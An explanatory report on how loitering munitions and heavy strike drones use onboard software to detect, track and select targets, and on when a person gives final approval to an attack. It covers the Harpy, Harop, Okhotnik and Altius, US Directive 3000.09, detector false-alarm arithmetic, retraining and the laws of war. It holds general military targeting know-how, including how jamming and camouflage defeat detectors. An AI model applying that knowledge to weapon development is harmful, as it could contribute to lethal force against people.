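# Target selection by onboard AI in loitering and heavy strike drones, and the question of final human approval

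## Types of drone, steps of an attack and degrees of human control

An armed drone is an aircraft with no crew aboard that carries a weapon or is itself one. Most depend on a person connected by radio link, who watches the drone's video and decides what to hit. Some now carry software that does part of that person's work by marking vehicles in the video, tracking them and steering the aircraft into them. A smaller number can also pick the target. Much of the dispute over these weapons concerns *final human approval*, in which a person sees the particular target and then decides that the attack may go ahead.

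### Loitering munitions, one-way attack drones and heavy strike drones

A *loitering munition* is a drone with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target and destroying itself. Sizes vary widely. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) describes the Rotem, a small multi-rotor craft that a single soldier operates for a squad. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), also sells the Mini Harpy, which weighs 50 kilograms, carries a 7-kilogram warhead up to 100 kilometres and stays up for at least 80 minutes. According to FlightGlobal, IAI's Harop is 2.5 metres long, with a 3-metre wingspan and a 23-kilogram warhead. The circling matters more than the size because it leaves time between launch and strike, during which either a person or a program has to choose a target.

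*One-way attack drones* also destroy themselves, but the long-range kind usually flies to a fixed point. The crew loads the route and coordinates before launch, so the drone doesn't select a target, and it may fly hundreds of kilometres without a link to an operator. The best-known example is the Iranian-designed Shahed. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts Russia's campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 at about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. First-person-view drones are also one-way weapons, but a pilot steers these small craft into the target by watching their video, so they need the link until the last seconds. The category is loose, since adding a camera and a radio to a long-range drone makes it more like a loitering munition.

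A *heavy strike drone* is a large reusable unmanned aircraft that releases bombs or missiles and returns to base. Russia's Okhotnik and Altius, for example, weigh tonnes and fly from runways, with a crew at a ground station. Because the aircraft is reusable, the crew can decline an attack and bring the bombs home. A loitering munition low on fuel is harder to bring back unless its maker built in a means of recovery. On a heavy drone, software might choose a target either on the aircraft or in the guided weapon it drops. A claim that the aircraft "is autonomous" could refer to either, or only to its ability to fly and land by itself.

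### The order of an attack

Armed forces treat the strike as one part of a longer process. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published military doctrines into four phases. Commanders set objectives; staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack; a unit carries out the mission; and someone assesses the result. Autonomous weapons operate in the mission phase, although the decision to use force may have begun well before it.

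Within the mission, a drone attack breaks down further. Suppose the drone is looking for an air-defence launcher:

1. **Search.** The drone flies over an area and points its sensors at the ground.
2. **Detect.** Something stands out from the background.
3. **Identify.** A person or a program works out what it is: a launcher, a lorry, a tractor.
4. **Select.** One particular object becomes the target.
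5. **Approve.** A person looks at that object and allows the attack, or refuses it.
6. **Strike.** The drone dives, or releases its weapon.
7. **Assess.** Somebody checks what the weapon hit and whether it needs hitting again.

People can be involved in any of these steps, and today they are involved in most of them. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single first-person-view drone hitting a target in Ukraine: a pilot, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer preparing the payload, and a commander, separate from the pilot, who decides whether to engage.

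Software can search, detect, identify, select, strike and assess, but approval exists only if a person performs it. Without a person at step five, selection leads straight to the strike. Blanchard and Bruun see this as the particular danger of autonomous weapons, because a false identification can lead at once to lethal force with no human input in between.

### Three degrees of human control

The usual vocabulary pictures the attack as a loop of decisions and asks where the person stands in relation to it.

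In a *human-approved engagement*, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the particular target ("human in the loop"). In a *human-supervised engagement*, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it ("human on the loop"). In a *fully autonomous engagement*, the weapon selects and attacks targets after launch, and no person can approve or stop the attack ("human out of the loop"). Engineers have devised finer numerical scales of autonomy, but the policy debate mostly uses these three degrees.

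Approval and supervision both put a person in front of a screen with a button, but they differ in what happens when that person does nothing. If the operator is distracted, undecided or too slow, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, whereas a weapon under supervision attacks unless the operator stops it.

Specialists define these degrees differently. In Popular Science's *Russia is building a tank that can pick its own targets*, Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, defined the first degree more narrowly, as a human both selecting the target and deciding to engage. The article concerned the Armata, a Russian tank whose makers planned a gun that would find a target by itself but need the crew's permission to fire. The magazine concluded that, by Verbruggen's definitions, the Armata falls somewhere between "in" and "on" the loop. By the definition used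 here, it is a human-approved engagement because the gun cannot fire without consent. Verbruggen worried that the human role in such designs might shrink to rubber-stamping. The definition used here does not rule that out, because it requires a person's approval but does not specify how carefully that person must check the target.

### Where US policy draws the line

Many writers on the subject borrow their definitions from Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive dates from 2012, and the quotations here come from its 2023 revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The White House ordered a further update in June 2026. The directive calls a weapon system *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, once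 activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide itself in, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. Neither definition mentions flying, so a drone that takes off, navigates and dives by itself is semi-autonomous if an operator chose the tank it hits. The directive also covers armed aircraft with pilots aboard, and a missile fired from one could be an autonomous weapon if it chose its own target after release.

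The directive classifies "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can halt an engagement, as a kind of autonomous weapon. It therefore counts both human-supervised and fully autonomous engagements as autonomous.

The semi-autonomous category is not limited to weapons that need final human approval. It includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch to a target that a person has already chosen. CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, a 2022 commentary, gives the Javelin and the Stinger as examples of weapons that do not qualify as autonomous because a person chooses the target. The category also includes missiles that find their target only after launch. For these, the Department of Defense relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the operator's intended targets are in the seeker's view when it switches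 on. The operator has selected the target but may not see it in the moments before impact.

Under the directive, an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single object. The directive's examples are a particular formation of enemy tanks, flight of aircraft or flotilla of vessels. A general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count. An operator could therefore select the tanks by a certain bridge, but a weapon set to attack any tank of a given model would be selecting the targets itself.

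It is less clear how closely the group must stay together. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in 2026 by an online journal of law and security, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, it is doubtful whether the commander's original choice still covers what they hit. The wording does not settle this question, which matters in practice because tanks ordinarily scatter under threat.

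A second difficulty is that the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, which is select and engage targets, but semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do, which is engage only targets an operator has selected. Many weapons might fit both definitions. Just Security discusses the Altius 600 and 700, small drones made by the American company Anduril and unrelated to the Russian Altius. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who can intervene in a mission the drone could otherwise complete by itself. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. If so, users operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, and the degree of human control depends as much on procedure as on engineering. The directive addresses part of this problem by requiring weapons with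 both modes to go through the approval process for autonomous weapons, unless an exemption applies.

US policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person can exercise this judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

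### The Harpy and the Harop

Two Israeli loitering munitions show the line in practice. The older one, the Harpy, dates from the late 1980s according to CSIS and attacks air-defence radars. A radar has to transmit to work, and its transmissions reveal its position. The Harpy can circle for hours while its receiver scans for these signals, and when it finds one, it homes in on the source and dives. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the manufacturer's current brochure, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". The company also advertises on its product page that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location.

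That selling point makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon under the directive. The people who launch it choose an area and a class of object, enemy radars, but not a particular radar, and they may not know that one is there. The weapon selects a radar when it picks up a signal.

The Harpy can select targets without modern AI, using a radio receiver and a stored description of the signals to look for. Machine learning, in which a program learns to recognise objects from large numbers of examples, is another way to build a weapon that selects targets. Blanchard and Bruun note that autonomous weapons in general match sensor readings against target profiles that people set in advance, and that some classifications even include landmines (Directive 3000.09 excludes mines). The Harpy's task is easy because its target broadcasts, but the signal carries no information about who or what is next to the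 antenna. A parked lorry does not broadcast, so finding one takes a camera and some means of interpreting the picture.

The Harop came later and, as usually described, returned target selection to a person. The Aviationist reports that IAI replaced the Harpy's radar seeker with a daylight and infrared camera, and its autonomous guidance with a "man in the loop". An operator in a control shelter watches the video and selects a target while the munition circles. The version FlightGlobal described uses a satellite link. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists a flight time of nine hours, up from six in FlightGlobal's older account, and says that the operator can abort an attack. The newer weapon thus has more human control over target selection than its predecessor, so autonomy does not always increase from one generation to the next.

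Accounts of the Harop conflict. The War Zone's *Meet Israel’s ‘Suicide Squad’ of Self-Sacrificing Drones* describes it as also having a radar seeker and being able to attack radars by itself. The 2025 brochure lists only the camera seeker and a "man-in-the-loop attack", so the operator-controlled version is better supported, though IAI may have built others. The Mini Harpy does carry both kinds of seeker, and IAI offers "Man in the Loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". A photograph of the aircraft or its wreckage would not by itself show which option its users had chosen.

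### Why jamming pushes decisions on board

The main reason to let software choose the target, rather than a person watching over a video link, is that the link can fail. CSIS calls the link the "tether" and regards it as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, which need it to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. Hills, distance and the curve of the Earth can break it. So can *jamming*, radio interference that cuts the link between drone and operator or blocks satellite navigation. Most drones that lose the link drift off course or crash. In a 2022 commentary, CSIS expected that both sides in Ukraine would deploy more jammers if the war dragged on, and that this would make Russia want more autonomy in its drones.

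Jamming can disrupt a drone's satellite navigation or its control link, and the two problems have different remedies. A drone that loses satellite navigation needs another way to work out where it is, which doesn't affect who chooses the target. IAI advertises the Harop as immune to this kind of jamming, but its operator still needs a working link to see the video and decide. Losing the control link is the harder problem, and its difficulty depends on the degree of human control.

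If jamming cuts the link to a drone that still needs human approval, the drone cannot attack. A drone under human supervision carries on with nobody able to stop it, and so becomes fully autonomous, unless its designers made it break off when it loses contact. Losing the link does not affect a weapon that never needed it. This makes full autonomy attractive to designers who keep losing drones to jamming, and the Congressional Research Service names the ability to operate where communications are degraded or denied as the expected military benefit of autonomous weapons.

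*Terminal lock-on* is a middle course in which software steers the drone through the last stretch to a target an operator has already chosen, even if the radio link fails. This helps most where jamming is strongest close to the target, and it leaves the selection with a person. It does not help a drone that loses contact before the operator has found a target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, allowed a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft to go on to a target that an authorised operator had already selected if communications failed, but required a design that prevented it from then selecting and engaging a new one by itself.

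## How onboard software finds, recognises and follows a target

Terminal lock-on requires software that can track one object in a video feed. When a drone selects its own target, nobody has pointed the object out, so the software must first find objects on the ground, label them and choose one. Armies and manufacturers use "AI" for all of these tasks and for navigation, so readers can learn little from a report of an "AI drone" about whether a person or the software chose the target.

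### From camera picture to steering command

Suppose a drone's camera films a lorry on a country road, a tractor in the next field and an air-defence launcher under some trees. The software receives the picture as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. A *detector*, a trained image-recognition program, searches the grid for patterns it has learned. To train it, developers collected many pictures in which people had drawn boxes around vehicles and named them, then adjusted the program until its boxes and names mostly matched the people's.

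The detector draws a box around each candidate object and attaches a label and a score. Here it might label the lorry "lorry" with a score of 92 out of 100, the launcher "launcher" with 74, and the tractor, wrongly, "launcher" with 41. The score reflects how closely the object resembles the training examples for that label. A score of 74 can be read as a 74 per cent chance of being right only if somebody has checked the scores against known results in similar conditions.

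The software then applies a *confidence threshold*, the score above which it treats a detection as real. With a threshold of 60, it discards the tractor and keeps the other two objects. At 80 it also discards the real launcher, and at 40 it counts the tractor as a launcher.

A person can then choose the target from the remaining objects on a screen, or the software can choose it by a rule, such as launchers before lorries.

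The drone moves, and the target may too, so the software has to find the same object again in every new image. It searches near the object's expected position for something that looks similar. Trees, smoke or a passing vehicle can make it lose the object or switch to a nearby one. If it switches, the drone may hit a vehicle that nobody chose, even if a person approved the original target.

The last step is steering. The software measures how far the target has drifted from its expected place in the picture, and the flight controls correct the course. This cycle repeats until impact. Steering works the same way whether a person or a program chose the target, so video of an accurate dive doesn't show which of them chose it.

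An operator who chooses the target may still rely on the detector to see it. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Мартищенко's article for Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service, quotes a speaker who said that a person might not see a target that the AI spots from a kilometre away and marks with a box. The operator is then judging an object that the software has already labelled.

Some recognition software runs on the ground and examines video the drone sends back. Bondar's CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes this arrangement for the Orion, a large Russian drone. Its maker, Kronshtadt, advertised an operator's workstation with AI to help process sensor data. Ukrainian specialists who examined recovered Orions found none of the advanced onboard computing that recognition in flight typically requires. Jamming the link to such a drone cuts off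 both the operator and the recognition software.

### Four functions that share the name "AI"

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* states that more than 70 systems using AI and computer vision help Ukrainian forces strike Russian targets. LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026) reported the statement on 18 August. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such technology, which would make "AI drone" too broad a term to distinguish one Ukrainian frontline drone from another.

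Companies sell the functions of onboard targeting software separately. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms that build self-contained modules for navigation, target recognition or the final approach that can fit many kinds of drone. The four relevant functions are navigation, terminal lock-on, recognition and choice of target.

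Navigation by camera replaces satellite positioning. The software compares the ground below with stored images whose coordinates it knows, and works out the drone's position from the match. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons, traces the method to the American Tomahawk cruise missile, which used a scene-matching system in the 1980s. A missile that navigates this way does not select a target, because it flies to a place somebody chose before launch.

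Terminal lock-on does not need to identify an object to follow it. The Russian Molniya, a cheap one-way drone, follows visual contrast and motion after its operator has marked the target, and Bondar stresses that it does not classify objects as armoured vehicles or anything else. Such a tracker would follow a tractor as readily as a tank. The operator has selected the target, provided the software stays on the same object. If the software loses that object and locks on to another vehicle, it has in effect selected a new target. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers to prevent this after a lost link.

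Headlines often describe automatic final guidance as finding targets. *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* ("AI drones find and destroy targets themselves"; Шподарева, 2026) reported that six of seven manufacturers had passed Ukrainian defence ministry trials and earned recommendations for purchase. The modules on trial provided automatic final guidance onto moving ground targets. Such guidance can work on a target a person has already found.

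Recognition labels an object by type, as the detector did with the lorry and the launcher. By itself it isn't target selection, since an operator can still pick one of several labelled objects, or none. But it influences the choice, because an operator under time pressure will probably look first at whatever the software has marked and may never notice an object it missed.

Target selection in the full sense means choosing among the recognised objects. If a rule in the software makes the choice and the drone then attacks without waiting for a person, the engagement is autonomous under the US definitions. Selection may be technically the easiest of the four, because a rule that ranks launchers above lorries is far simpler than a program that can tell them apart. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that existing hardware and software already make it possible to remove the request for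 human confirmation. They are right that this is simple, but it also removes the person who might have caught the detector's mistakes.

### Ukraine's account of its mid-range drones

Ukraine's defence ministry has described "middle strike" drones that combine these functions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (11 June 2026). The drones attack supply routes, depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front, where jamming and false satellite signals make ordinary navigation unreliable.

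Planning software first plots a route around known air defences and jammers. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator then flies the drone to a designated target area, where the onboard software takes over. The software works out the drone's position by matching roads, rivers and the shape of the land against stored satellite images. It then searches the video for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on a valid target and steers the drone into a dive.

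Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* quotes the ministry as saying that the AI identifies the launcher or radar at an air-defence position and "automatically designates the target". Two months later, the ministry wrote in *Smart weapons* that a human operator makes the final decision on both selecting and engaging targets.

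Both statements could be true if an operator has already picked a particular launcher, perhaps from reconnaissance pictures, and the drone only has to find it again at the end of the flight. Ukrainska Pravda's summary gives this reading some support, since it describes the software locking on to "the designated equipment or structure" once it identifies it. But "designated" could also mean a type of equipment. An operator who sends a drone to hit any launcher it finds in an area has chosen only the area and the type of target. Directive 3000.09 would class that drone as autonomous, because a general type of target does not count as a specific target group.

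The ministry's descriptions fit either reading. The ministry doesn't explain what the drone does if it finds two launchers, or one the operator didn't expect, or whether the operator can still watch the final dive and stop it. Those details would show the degree of human control more clearly than the word "operator" does.

### Why most detections can be wrong

A drone that searches a wide area can raise more false alarms than true detections, even with an accurate detector, because most of what it sees is not a target. Suppose its camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 5 are real targets. The detector finds 95 per cent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else. That produces about 10 false alarms from the other 995 objects, against roughly 5 true detections.

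Raising the confidence threshold removes most of the false alarms and some of the real targets with them. Suppose that the detection rate falls to 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets detected, out of 5 | 4.75 | 4 |
| False alarms, out of 995 other objects | 9.95 | 0.995 |
| Share of detections that are right | 32% | 80% |
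| Share of real targets missed | 5% | 20% |

At the looser threshold, only about one detection in three is correct, so a drone that dived on its first detection would usually hit something other than a target. At the stricter threshold, about four detections in five are correct, but the drone misses one real target in five.

The general formula needs three quantities. Let *p* be the share of objects that are real targets, which statisticians call the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then

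share of detections that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The base rate can matter more than the quality of the detector. If the drone uses the same looser threshold over a place where 500 of the 1,000 objects are real targets, it makes 475 true detections and 5 false ones, so about 99 per cent are right. A drone sent against an armoured column is therefore much more dependable than the same drone sent to search farmland or a town.

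The arithmetic is based on a single yes-or-no test per object, but a drone takes many pictures of the same object. Requiring several detections in a row removes some errors, such as a box that appears briefly when light catches a roof. It helps less with the tractor, which may look like a launcher in every picture from that angle.

No threshold is correct on technical grounds alone. If the software misses a target, the attacker loses an opportunity and perhaps a drone, while a false alarm may kill someone who had nothing to do with the fighting. Whoever sets the threshold weighs these risks against each other, usually before anyone knows what the drone will find. With human approval, the software can use a loose threshold to suggest candidates, but this only helps if the operator rejects the bad ones.

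A single accuracy figure shows none of this. Shephard Media's *Russia claims to have developed AI-based aiming system for kamikaze drone* reports that the designer of the Gadfly, a small Russian first-person-view drone, claims 90 per cent accuracy for a system that identifies targets and helps attack them. The accompanying video showed boxes around moving lorries, targets in woodland and other drones. If the figure means that the system finds nine in ten real targets, the number of false alarms is still unknown. If it means the share of all objects that the system classifies correctly, it could be misleading, because a program that never detected anything would be 99.5 per cent accurate in the example above, where it would be right about 995 objects out of 1,000.

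The same ambiguity affects an argument for sending drones in large numbers. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN write that even a 25 per cent error rate stops mattering to the attacker when the weapons are cheap and plentiful. This holds for missed targets, because another drone may find what the first overlooked, but false alarms increase with the number of strikes. If a quarter of strikes hit the wrong object, 1,000 strikes produce 250 wrong hits.

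### Measured performance and its limits

Armed forces seldom publish test results for their detectors in enough detail to fill in such a table. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that software from Avengers Labs, its platform for training military AI, detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment shown in video streams and takes 2.2 seconds to detect a single item. The software analyses video in Vezha, a module of the army's DELTA combat system, so these figures don't show how well a smaller program on board a drone would do.

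The platform misses 30 per cent of the equipment in view, even though it is built on 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate with the 70 per cent detection rate, so nobody can calculate how many of the detections are right. When software helps a person search hours of video, finding most of the vehicles quickly is useful even with some false alarms, because the person can dismiss them, but a drone with no link has nobody to check its detections.

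An overall figure also averages over easy and hard conditions. Fog and rain reduce contrast, snow changes the background, and darkness forces a switch from a daylight camera to a thermal one, in which the same lorry looks quite different. A vehicle that fills the frame in the last seconds may be only a few pixels when the drone first has to detect it. Developers try to cover these differences by training on varied examples. The ministry's Brave1 Dataroom, which more than 100 companies use, holds visual and thermal images taken in different weather and at different times of day, though it focuses on intercepting aerial targets. Varied training data makes failure in bad weather less likely, but developers still need to test the software in those conditions to measure how well it performs.

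Russian crews have painted vehicles with high-contrast zebra stripes, which experts cited by Euromaidan Press say are meant to confuse models trained on standard vehicle shapes and camouflage. A person would still easily recognise a striped lorry, but the software may fail because it relies on whatever patterns separated the classes in its training pictures, and those can include the usual colours and outlines. Once developers add pictures of striped vehicles to the training data, the stripes could make a vehicle easier to find.

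Decoys cause the opposite error, in which the detector mistakes an imitation for a real target. Ukraine's ministry says its mid-range drones compare an object's shape, surface and engine heat to tell real equipment from imitations. Combining these should help, since an inflatable launcher with the right shape would normally lack a warm engine. But a real launcher also looks cold after hours with its engine off, so a strict heat test would reject some real targets. The ministry gives no success rate for the method.

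Unfamiliar scenes are harder to prepare for because nobody knows in advance what they will contain. A detector trained on open fields can give wrong labels with high scores when used over a rail yard full of long metal objects. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued that drones with such narrow trained functions still needed an operator to identify targets and to retrain the model for new or complex environments. Some drones have since appeared to identify targets without an operator. Bondar judges that Russia's V2U has probably attacked with full autonomy, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports a similar finding about a Molniya that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Those cases suggest that armies may use such drones before solving the problem of unfamiliar scenes.

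### Retraining and what it can break

A detector gets worse as the battlefield changes unless its developers retrain it. Vehicles get new paint, nets and cages, seasons alter the background, and new equipment appears that was not in the training images. Retraining means collecting recent examples, labelling them, adjusting the model and loading the new version onto the drones. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies favour small models trained on small datasets. Such models are quicker to update, but a small dataset probably covers fewer situations.

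Bondar describes Mushtra-E, a product of the Russian company Kronshtadt, as a system that automates the full cycle of taking in data, validating it, retraining the neural networks and redeploying them. Kronshtadt developed it with GosNIIAS, a state aviation research institute that maintains its own training database for image recognition. Customers can install it at a permanent airbase, with a field unit or at an air force headquarters, and can link the installations into a hierarchy. It accepts only trusted data from the user's own aircraft, so an air force does not have to give sensitive images or models to anyone else.

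That restriction also makes it harder for an enemy to slip misleading pictures into the training data. However, it makes the data less varied, because a unit that has flown only over winter fields can supply only images of winter fields. A model adjusted heavily towards new examples can also lose some of its accuracy on old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A detector retrained in January might therefore recognise snow-covered launchers better than before but perform worse in spring.

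Wrong labels can cause slower damage. If an automated retraining cycle uses the detector's own past detections as examples, a tractor it once mistook for a launcher may be labelled a launcher in the new training data and reinforce the mistake. Retraining can also shift the detector's scores, so that a threshold that used to let through one false alarm in a thousand lets through ten. An operator would see the same boxes and numbers on the screen, with no sign that their meaning had changed.

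The remedy is to test each new version on a fixed set of old and new pictures before it is used in flight. In Bondar's description of Mushtra-E, validation comes between taking in the data and retraining, which suggests that the system checks the incoming pictures. It is unclear whether it also tests the retrained model. If field units retrain separately, two drones of the same type may carry detectors that behave differently, and testing one would not show how the other performs.

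It is also uncertain how much Mushtra-E has done in practice. Bondar treats it as evidence of Kronshtadt's competence in object recognition, but notes that no public information confirms whether the company's drones or workstations use AI software. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Russia's defence ministry has since opened a broader source of training data. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reported in October 2026 that more than 40 organisations had joined a service offering combat footage from several types of drone. The ministry also created a standard classifier, a common scheme for labelling what the footage shows. Developers upload their results, and the service checks that they are complete and in the required format, which would not necessarily catch a wrong label.

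### Why a correct label does not make an attack lawful

Even a detector that never confused a launcher with a tractor would give an attacker only part of the information needed to judge whether a strike is lawful. Under the laws of war, attackers may direct strikes only at military objectives. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, says an object qualifies if it contributes to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Both conditions depend on more than the object's type.

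Software can recognise a vehicle's type without establishing whether the vehicle is a lawful target. A lorry has the same outline whether it is carrying shells or flour. A civilian car can become a military objective if soldiers use it to move ammunition, while a military ambulance keeps its protection as long as its crew does not use it to harm the enemy. Russia and Ukraine both operate the same models of Soviet-designed tank, so recognising the model correctly doesn't even establish which army a tank belongs to.

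It is even harder to tell whether a person is a lawful target. The Ukrainian training data includes infantry among its targets, and a detector may learn to find soldiers reliably. But the law forbids attacking a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The visible sign may be a gesture or a lack of movement, and a label such as "infantry" covers these soldiers as well as those who may lawfully be attacked.

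An attack on a military objective can also be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. To judge this, a commander needs to know what surrounds the target and how much its destruction matters to the operation. A camera may show an apartment block beside a launcher but not the families sheltering in the basement, and the detector's score for the launcher would be the same whether or not anyone was in the building.

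## What is claimed and what is documented about the Okhotnik and the Altius

A detector cannot judge whether an attack is lawful, so it matters whether a person looks at the target before a heavy strike drone releases a bomb. Since 2019, Russian officials, engineers and newspapers have said that two such aircraft, the Okhotnik and the Altius, will have onboard AI. Most of their claims concern flying, avoiding air defences or scouting on behalf of a pilot. In a few cases they have said that the drone will find and attack targets by itself, but there is no public evidence that either aircraft has done so.

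### The two aircraft and their status

The S-70 Okhotnik ("hunter") is a jet drone from Sukhoi, the bureau that designed Russia's Su-57 stealth fighter. It is a flying wing, with no tail or separate fuselage, and is as big as a crewed combat aircraft. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's $15 million stealth drone is back*, it has a 19-metre wingspan, weighs more than 20 tonnes and can carry 2.8 tonnes of weapons in an internal bay. Its claimed range is 6,000 kilometres.

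The Okhotnik programme has missed its delivery dates. Pickrell (2020) reported in *Russia is talking about giving its stealthy 'Hunter' drone an air-to-air combat …* that the defence ministry wanted the first aircraft in 2024. By January 2024, Forecast International expected no series deliveries before December of that year, and perhaps none until 2025 (*Russian Stealth Combat Drone Nearing Production*, 2024). The National Interest's *Russia's New S-70 Okhotnik Stealth Drone Might Actually Happen* cites Vladimir Artyakov, deputy head of the state conglomerate Rostec, as saying that the drone was still in preliminary testing while the factory prepared a pilot batch.

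In October 2025 www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site, repeated another site's claim that mass production of the Okhotnik had begun, but it named no unit that had received an aircraft. Großwald's *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik*, a defence briefing updated in July 2026, found no visible sign of the series production forecast for 2024. MiGFlug's *Russia Says Its Two-Seat Su-57 Will Fly Combat AI* (2026), a commentary from August, also describes the drone as not yet in series service. Sukhoi's parent company, the United Aircraft Corporation, publicises its deliveries. In November 2026 Коммерсантъ's *ОАК передала ВКС России партию модернизированных Су-57* (2026) reported that the corporation had announced a new batch of Su-57s. No similar announcement has appeared for the Okhotnik, so it was probably still a prototype in late 2026.

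The Altius is a slower, propeller-driven aircraft that can fly for more than a day. According to a 2020 digest of Russian reporting published by the trade site Air Recognition, the project ran into trouble in Kazan and moved in late 2018 to the Ural Civil Aviation Plant in Yekaterinburg. In 2019 the plant presented the Altius-U, a version with satellite communications that let operators control it far beyond the range of a ground antenna. That December the defence ministry ordered development of another version, the Altius-RU, as the basis for Russia's future heavy drones. Batch production had not begun when the digest was published. The aircraft's planned weapons were Grom gliding bombs with a range of 120 kilometres.

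Russia's Okhotnik and Altius drones share their names with other weapons. Anduril's Altius-600M and Altius-700M are American loitering munitions. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm of Altius-700* (2026) describes an August 2026 test in which Anduril's drones detected targets autonomously and exchanged data with one another. Someone who read only the phrase "Altius drones" could take this as proof of a Russian capability. A Russian gun module is also called Okhotnik, so a report that "Okhotnik" aims or fires automatically may not be about Sukhoi's drone.

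### Two versions of the Altius in one newspaper report

The strongest claim about the Altius comes from the Russian daily Izvestia, which in 2020 cited defence industry sources on a planned upgrade. According to Air Recognition's digest of the report, the drone would plot routes around air defences without human intervention, find and attack important targets, including headquarters, communication hubs and missile launchers, and return to base. Engineers were to install the equipment by the end of that year and then begin tests.

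If the drone found a launcher and bombed it without asking for permission, its software would have selected the target. The engagement would be human-supervised if an operator could monitor it by satellite link and stop it, and fully autonomous if nobody could. The digest mentions neither a way to stop the attack nor a request for permission, although "find and attack" could omit the request for brevity.

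Further down, the same report gives a different account, in which the pilots of a Su-57 detect a target and send its coordinates to the Altius over a protected channel, and the drone then completes the mission "without human interference". In this version a person selects the target, and the drone works out its route and where to release the bomb, using information from headquarters about enemy air defences. If the pilots have seen the specific target and the drone cannot attack until they send the order, this is a human-approved engagement, because the software acts by itself only after the pilots have decided.

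In another, less definite passage, the drone simply "obtains coordinates". These might come from headquarters, where staff could have picked the target from reconnaissance pictures some hours earlier. A person would still have chosen the target, but perhaps nobody would have looked at it shortly before the strike.

Coordinates are enough for hitting a headquarters building but may not be for a launcher on wheels. A gliding bomb covering its full 120 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour would take nine minutes, and a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could travel 4.5 kilometres in that time. The bomb would then hit an empty field or something else that had since moved there. A designer could reduce this problem by having the drone or the bomb look for the launcher again near the original point. But if it accepted any launcher it found, the software would be choosing a target that the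 pilots might never have seen. The same difficulty arises with the hypothetical tank formation that scatters before a swarm of drones arrives.

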